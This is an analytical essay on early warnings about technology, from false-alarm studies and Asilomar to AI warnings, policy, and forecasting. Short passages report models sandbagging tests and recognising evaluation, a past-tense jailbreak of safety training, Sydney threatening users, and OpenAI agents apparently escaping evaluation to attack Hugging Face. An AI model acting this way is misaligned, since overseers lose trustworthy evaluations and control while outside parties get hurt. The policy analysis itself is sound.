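The earlier examples used mostly invented costs and probabilities. Real ones have to come from past warnings, and the best-known collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a series that began in 2001. The first volume described 14 missed alarms, including asbestos, in which somebody noticed a danger early and nobody acted in time. It advised governments to respond to ignorance as well as to known risks, and to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting whenever there are reasonable grounds for concern.

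A collection of missed alarms can't show how often alarms are false. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, two researchers searched for such examples.

### How many alarms were false

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* examines 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. Hansen and Tickner found them by searching books, articles and websites and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had first analyzed the cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Four of the 88 counted as real false alarms, meaning that a government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that it didn't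 exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

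Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their count doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because most of the 88 cases came from four works that criticize overreaction. It measures how well these critics chose their examples, not what share of all warnings are false. To measure that share, somebody would have to collect every warning from a certain period, before knowing how any of them turned out, and then follow them all.

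The test also makes a false alarm very hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. If all 32 unsettled dangers turned out not to exist, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the researchers sometimes identified real dangers by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical links as proven causes. Such criteria can count a nonexistent danger as real, which might be why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. But the list of supposed overreactions included acid rain, the ozone layer and second-hand smoke, so critics of precaution have made some bad mistakes too.

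The most important omission for anyone deciding whether to warn the public is the 11 alarms that governments never acted on, because a false warning can do harm without any new law. In 1998, a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case isn't among the four. But many British parents stopped vaccinating their children. In 2012 and 2013, doctors reported more than 1,200 cases of measles in an outbreak centered on Swansea in Wales, and one man died.

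### A mistake that was reasonable at the time

One of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found began in January 1976, when soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Officials relied on research indicating that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

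The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the program because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. Federal, state and local agencies had spent about $124 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost the federal government another $100 million.

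It may still have been right to act. The milder of the two previous flu pandemics had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 7%. At the eventual cost of roughly $224 million, the threshold would have been between 11% and 12%. These thresholds don't count the deaths that vaccination might have prevented or caused.

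A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This was close to a conditional commitment and would have prevented most of the harm. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of it, although some members reportedly considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. Hansen and Tickner say that more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms. This is doubtful for swine flu, because a British team had already given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and officials knew about the result when they went ahead.

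### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and colleagues asked whether the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody knew, so Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The scientists said the dangers were only potential. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health to consider guidelines and proposed an international meeting early the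 next year.

As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, after tests and experience revealed no special danger. In 1982, American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

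The pause lasted only about seven months, but some research on tumor viruses waited years for permission or for secure laboratories. Concern also spread beyond the scientists who gave the warning, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of citizens studied them. James Watson later said he had made a mistake by signing the letter.

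The 1974 letter is probably the best example of an alarm that helped research instead of replacing it. It admitted ignorance, named the experiments and called for the meeting that would end the pause. But it worked under favorable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, governments paid for most of them, and hardly anyone expected to make money from them soon. The meeting, at Asilomar, dealt carefully with accidents, but the organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up a huge secret weapons program that would use the new methods, which was a more serious danger than accidents.

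### Szilard's silence and Szilard's letter

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried both secrecy and warning. In 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, although he didn't yet know which element would work. After chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, he feared Germany would build a bomb and asked physicists in America and France to stop publishing their results.

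Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to keep its fission research secret. In April 1939 it reported that a splitting uranium atom released more than enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Two days later, the chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of nuclear explosives. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals began to hold back papers on fission. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

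Szilard's own warning was private. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. Roosevelt set up a committee, which obtained $6,000 for experiments. The letter contributed to the atomic bomb project but may not have been decisive, since progress stayed slow until 1941, when a British report argued that a bomb was practical. By the end of the war the United States had spent about $2 billion, and the two bombs it dropped had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people.

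The Germans had started work on nuclear energy but were nowhere near a bomb, as Allied investigators discovered in late 1944. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. But he and Szilard couldn't have known this in 1939, and keeping quiet might have left Hitler with the only bomb.

Once the government had acted on the warning, Szilard couldn't control what it did. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists at the Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms, but Truman didn't see the petition before the bombs were dropped.

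### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company didn't know how people would misuse it, but worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It released only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

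By then two graduate students at Brown University had trained and released their own copy with about $50,000 of computing, so holding back the model had delayed its spread by roughly six months. During that time, few outside researchers could test OpenAI's claims about it, and critics accused the company of seeking publicity. The delay did little direct harm, but "too dangerous to release" became a joke that people still repeat when an AI company announces a worrying result. The episode also led more AI researchers to think about misuse before publishing a model.

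Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it made the decision, looked back on it in June 2024 in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He thought the company had been broadly right about the types of misuse but wrong about the timing, since they became a serious problem only with later models. He had come to prefer a few policies that would be good in any future to a confident bet on policies designed for one future. The disclosure he called for in his talk the next year fits this approach well, and better than his insistence that AI is a real creature.

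### A warning about bacteria that nobody can build

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either, so it could spread widely and be impossible to remove.

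The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages along with the warning. They thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project.

The warning led to meetings in 2025, including conferences in Paris and Manchester. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, recommended a moratorium. Scientists mostly agreed that no one should build a whole mirror organism, but disagreed about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins. It could help produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also be a big step toward a living mirror cell.

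So far, people have given up little by heeding the warning about mirror bacteria, because nobody sells them and researchers can still study mirror molecules. This is an advantage of warning early, before companies have invested in a technology and people depend on it. A drawback is that the warning may never be tested, because if everyone heeds it, nobody will build the organism that could show whether the scientists were right.

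### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Robin Hanson worried that people would hold early AI warnings against later ones. In his interview with AI Impacts, he compared people who give early warnings to enthusiasts for space colonization, who have announced for 50 years that its time has come. When it does come, the public may dismiss the news as more enthusiasm. Others have predicted for at least 70 years that robots are about to arrive. Hanson thinks an engineer can safely say that a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and should be fixed, but one who predicts that it will break soon loses credibility if it doesn't. He also thinks a hundred experts can keep their warnings careful, but not with 100,000 fans shouting along.

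Tornado warnings can be used to test this, because there are thousands of them and about three-quarters are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. It found that when an area's rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between areas), a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

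Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the amount of notice people get have effects of similar size. The National Weather Service therefore couldn't save lives simply by issuing more or fewer warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters later adopted a higher threshold for issuing warnings, which made them more likely to miss tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover. Fewer warnings also save people time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values the time Americans spent under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004 at $2.7 billion a year.

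Surveys give a less consistent picture. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning and asked what they had done. A county's actual false alarm rate predicted how people behaved, but not how many false alarms they thought there had been. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports on surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where the actual rate predicted neither behavior nor belief. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. If residents don't know how often their local warnings are false, it is hard to see how false alarms alone could make them stop listening. Some of the extra deaths may be due to other differences between areas that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure.

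An experiment can rule out such differences. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads for each of a series of winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers varied how cautious the students' computer-generated advice was. The table shows how the advice would have worked out over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing.

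| The computer advised salting when the chance of frost was at least | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Students made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change the quality of their decisions or how often they followed the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as saying they had found the first significant cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though its size was moderate. Fewer false alarms aren't always better because, as the table shows, the computer had to miss 11 of the 18 freezing nights to lower the rate from 68% to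 53%.

Telling students the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar result from another experiment. Plain recommendations were less effective in that experiment because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Combining a recommendation with a probability kept most of the benefits of both.

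These results support a mild version of Hanson's worry. False alarms probably do some damage, but Americans still take shelter from tornadoes even though most warnings are false, whereas Aesop's villagers stopped coming altogether. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Someone who hears a tornado warning knows within an hour or so whether the storm came, and will probably hear another before long, but nobody can say when a warning about superintelligence has turned out to be false.

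### When a quiet year counts against a warning

Scott Alexander thinks people often count a warning as false when it wasn't. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, then ignores the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg and is fine again. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because saying a dose might be dangerous isn't a prediction that it will be. Alexander thinks critics of AI safety make the patient's mistake when they point out that people worried about each new size of AI model and nothing terrible happened.

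How much trust a speaker should lose depends on what they said. Suppose people start out thinking it equally likely that a speaker is right about a yearly chance of disaster and that there is no danger at all. After three quiet years, the probability that the speaker is right falls to:

- 48.5% if the speaker gave a 2% chance each year;
- about 26% if the speaker gave a 30% chance;
- 0.1% if the speaker gave a 90% chance.

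Alexander uses the first figure in an example about the war in Ukraine. The same calculation explains why the public keeps trusting Hanson's careful engineer but not the confident one. For instance, if Paul Christiano's warning of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months proves wrong, how much that should count against him depends on the probability he had in mind.

But Alexander acknowledges that his argument works only for dangers that must arrive eventually. He gives the example of someone who predicts before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely each time, so the speaker should gradually lose credibility. He thinks AI is different because it would be surprising if it could never hack important systems or help terrorists. This is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't show that AI must eventually escape human control. Someone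 who thinks AI is an ordinary tool would deny that any level of capability leads to that. Years without a disaster should then count as weak evidence for their view, unless the danger was expected only once AI became much more capable.

### What followed the AI warnings

Nobody can yet say whether the main AI warnings were true, but we can look at what happened after them. The March 2023 letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

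The letter failed in its immediate aim, because no leading company announced the pause it asked for. Elon Musk, who signed it, had founded an AI company, xAI, that same month. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and about $400 billion in 2025, much of it on data centers for AI. They might have spent even more without the warnings, but these figures show no slowdown.

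Public opinion did change. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so during the same months people were trying chatbots, reading about cheating students and worrying about their jobs. The polls can't separate the effect of the alarms from the effect of these experiences. They still help test Hanson's worry. In 2025 the share was 50%, so two years without a catastrophe had not made the public noticeably more relaxed.

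The effect on governments is easier to trace. The day after the May statement compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking at the issue very carefully. About a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also set up a government institute to test advanced models. Given the timing and Sunak's own words, the warnings probably helped to bring about these steps, though ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas.

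The warnings influenced other laws less than their dates suggest. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. President Biden issued an order in October 2023 that required companies to tell the government about the safety tests of their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a demanding safety bill in 2024. A year later the state passed SB 53, a weaker transparency law that Anthropic supported. By 2025 many politicians were less receptive to the warnings. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration.

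The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence attracted more than 100,000 signatures, from people as different as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and several Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute, which organized it, also published a poll in which 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favored developing it as fast as possible. The poll deserves some caution because a campaigning group published it and the wording of a question about an unfamiliar technology can change the answers a lot. Companies continued their work after the statement, and about two weeks later Microsoft announced the team that would work on its "Humanist Superintelligence".

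The 2026 appeals came partly from people who could act on them. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day waits went further than anything a leading company did in response to the 2023 letter. But faster progress and the accident at OpenAI had also given companies reasons to slow down. The appeals may have made slowing down easier by showing each company that its rivals were worried too. They don't explain OpenAI's pause, which followed the accident, or the delay to GPT-5.6, which resulted from officials' own findings.

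## Whether research can answer in time

People who want to study AI before warning anyone hope for cases like GPT-5.6, in which officials reached a finding before OpenAI had fully released the model. But in the accident at OpenAI, the company paused its work only after its agents had attacked somebody. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of danger, waiting for a study was better than warning at once only if the study had about an 85% chance of producing a result before the point of no return. An estimate that high is hard to defend for the most capable systems.

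### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Officials who act early may introduce ineffective or harmful rules, which can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the public stays exposed to the risks.

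Many regulators face a choice like this, but what they study usually stays the same. A drug is the same molecule at the end of a trial as it was at the start, whereas a developer may have replaced an AI system by the time researchers finish assessing it. The safety report also went out of date quickly. It came out in February 2026, covered evidence from before December 2025, and reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had published its 3.1-hour result at an 80% success rate. The report also judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but by September Amodei feared that AI agents would soon be able to take over the internet.

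The writers trace the dilemma mainly to gaps in scientific understanding and to information companies keep private. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests. They also have more capable systems than the ones they sell. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Nobody knows how long the scientific gaps will take to close, but governments could fairly soon require companies to disclose more.

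### What tests before release miss

Companies test their models before releasing them. If those tests were reliable, they would nearly always provide the answer in time, at least for dangers that begin with release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three reasons why the tests are unreliable.

Many tests don't measure what they are meant to. A model can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, so its score overstates its ability. Models can also score below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Models have also become more likely to recognize when they are being tested.

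Good test scores are also weak evidence of how a model will behave with real users. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models that had done well on benchmarks sometimes gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

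Finally, testers can't think of everything that users will try. Researchers got around some models' safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

These faults are hard to correct for because they bias scores in different directions. Shortcuts make a model look more capable than it is and sandbagging makes it look less capable, so a regulator can't simply add a safety margin to every score. Companies have partly solved this with commitments that apply when they can't rule out a danger, so even an inconclusive test leads to a decision. But these commitments only work if somebody has already thought of the danger and written a test for it.

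The tests may also come too late. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently got out while OpenAI was still evaluating them, and a test used only to decide whether to release a model would not prevent an accident like that.

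### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent anyone from collecting it. When California's governor vetoed the state's safety bill in 2024, he said that AI rules had to rest on empirical evidence and science. But companies hold much of that evidence and publish what suits them. After the "Sydney" chatbot began threatening users, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer can use an engineer's worried email in court. Officials may therefore see no evidence of harm because nobody was required to record it.

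Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They concede that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

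Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including a register of leading models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. The United States, Britain and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. Developers might object that the information will lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that it would do so only if it persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

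This makes the evidence dilemma much milder. Acting early is dangerous mostly with substantive rules, and a government can pass process rules while it decides on the substantive ones. Some people on the other side of the debate already accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the paper quotes as skeptics, also want transparency rules, and the 17 researchers behind another call for evidence-based policy asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" measures.

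The best reply is that a process rule also rests on a guess about what AI is like, because officials have to decide who must report and what. One proposal is to register every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues say the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork, but the rule could also miss dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power each time it answers, instead of during training. A dangerous model might therefore stay below the training limit, and officials who trusted the register would think they were watching everything important. Compulsory test reports have a similar weakness if the tests don't predict how models behave.

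This reply is a strong objection to only some process rules. A duty to report accidents works whatever causes the accident, and a whistleblower can describe a danger that no regulator had imagined. These measures also leave the fewest assumptions to revise if AI turns out to be something unexpected. But an accident report arrives after the accident, so they help only if small accidents come before large ones.

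### How the forecasts fared

Anyone who plans to act later needs an idea of how much time is left. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Many came from a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
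|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |
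| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion a year |
| Most forecasters | No large effects on GDP or employment yet | None yet |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and since he didn't know whether this would last, he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% took about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had expected the same progress to raise a score from 10% to only 12%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and his forecast for AI companies'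 revenue may now turn out too high.

Other forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. It may be a coincidence that the biggest miss was on a dangerous ability, but an early warning would have been especially useful there.

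Underestimating how fast AI is improving can ruin a plan that depends on noticing a problem in time. Suppose AI will become dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and a government needs 12 months to put safeguards in place. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in those 12 months, so the government has to start when AI can do 20-hour tasks. An official who expects a doubling every six months would wait until AI can do 40-hour tasks. The remaining two doublings would take only eight months, and the safeguards would be four months late. The four-month doubling time is the slower end of Williams's estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

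In general, a warning system has to go off when AI's ability reaches the dangerous level divided by 2^(*r*/*d*), where *r* is the time people need to respond and *d* is the doubling time. Shortening the response time helps as much as a better forecast. If the government in the example could act in four months, it could wait until AI reached 80-hour tasks, and it would know much more by then.

Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. A government that needs a year to act would therefore have to begin when a company predicts a dangerous ability, without waiting to see it. Relying on these forecasts is awkward because the leaders who make them have products to sell.

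The forecasts about GDP and employment were largely accurate, which suggests that people have more time to deal with AI's effects on the economy than with what it can do in a laboratory. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for study, at least for harms that come from people using AI.

Better forecasting tools may come from AI itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now probably predict events about as well as the best human forecasters. This would make it easy to update forecasts daily. But superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, so matching them isn't enough to forecast AI progress well.

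### The same results, read two ways

Timely data are useful only if people can agree on how to interpret them. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers often disagree because they hold different, rarely stated ideas of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity, measurable in any system. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, and that no common scale can rank them.

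Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put the realist idea into a formula. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*<sub>*μ*</sub>*V*<sub>*μ*</sub>(*π*)

where *V*<sub>*μ*</sub>(*π*) is how well the agent does in environment *μ*, and *w*<sub>*μ*</sub> is how much that environment counts. Pluralists doubt that there are correct weights. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have walked, which works well on open sand but would work badly in a forest. Suppose an ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, and a bird scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights the bird wins, by 0.55 to 0.50. If the desert counts for 70%, the ant wins, by 0.66 to 0.49.

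The two camps also interpret AI results differently. Larger models trained on more data do better at many tasks, and their performance improves along smooth curves. Realists see this as progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see it as developers getting better at the tests they chose. When a model fails at planning, realists look for a missing part that engineers can add. Pluralists take the failure as a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a mind.

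Realists and pluralists also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Realists tend to think something new has emerged, while pluralists suspect that the suddenness comes from how the task is scored. For example, suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its success rate at each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task jumps from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

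Researchers can settle that last dispute by scoring each step separately. But more data won't settle whether a model that gives correct sums is "really" doing arithmetic, because the two camps disagree about what counts as arithmetic. Oldenburg and colleagues want researchers to say which kind of disagreement they are having, and this seems sensible to ask before funding a study meant to end an argument.

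Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the pluralists here. They say that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale and that people should ask instead about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies with an earlier paper's joke proof that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size is badly defined, since a long thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

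The joke works when one thing is ahead on nearly every measure. It helps less with systems that are far ahead on some tasks and behind on others. Leading models were still like this in early 2026, when they could answer expert science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. People can study danger without agreeing about intelligence, though. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that a pluralist could compare systems by how dangerous they are to other agents.

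Figures on how people use AI lead to similar disputes. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It adds that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Figures on how much AI speeds up work inside those organizations might settle the dispute, but a larger survey wouldn't.

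### When both sides expect the same years

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote an essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three *AI 2027* authors after the researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together. The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

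They agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. None of them expected "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can do but faster and more cheaply, before 2029. Until it arrives, even the people who wrote *AI 2027* broadly regard AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

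This is bad news for anyone who hopes to learn what AI is by watching it for a few years. The effect of an observation on two rival views depends on how strongly each one predicted it:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under one view ÷ probability under the other)

If AI has a 90% chance of passing most tests by 2028 under both views, the likelihood ratio is 1, so its passing them would not change the odds between the views. Both groups could be right about everything until 2028 and be no closer to agreement.

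According to the AI Futures Project, the main dispute is whether AI will start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. The project doesn't predict a sudden jump before then. Growth can be continuous and still extremely fast, like the slope of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it." The clearest evidence might therefore come from the loop itself, and by then it could be too late to do much in response.

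Events have been more informative than the essay led people to expect, because one of its shared predictions failed. Both groups thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but in 2026 it solved famous open problems in mathematics. An event that surprises both sides can still help decide between them if it surprises one side more. Neither group published a probability for this prediction, but suppose *AI 2027* had given its failure a 10% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 2%. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then favor the first by five to one.

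Narayanan and Kapoor have a fair answer. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, but in fields such as medicine or government, AI has to learn from the real world, and they expect progress there to be slow. So success in mathematics, though impressive, is weak evidence about progress in those fields. But they accept that recursive self-improvement would count against their view, so the most useful research would measure how much AI speeds up AI development. METR's attempt to measure this at Anthropic was inconclusive.

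Both groups called for measurements that would tell their two futures apart in advance, and said they were working on some. A good one would test something they already disagree about. *AI 2027* treats scores on certain tests of research skills as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores on such tests don't mean that AI can do the actual job. Researchers could record the scores at AI laboratories and then check how much work people there still have to do. If the scores rise and the human work doesn't fall, that would favor Narayanan and Kapoor, and the result could come well before any loop of AI improving AI began.

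The groups agreed on some policies without waiting for those measurements, because decisions like these don't require knowing what AI is first. The Asterisk essay supports independent audits, more technical expertise in government and keeping current AI from controlling critical systems. It also supports having governments watch for a secret burst of rapid AI progress inside a company, which both groups consider dangerous.

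### Whether safety research is keeping up

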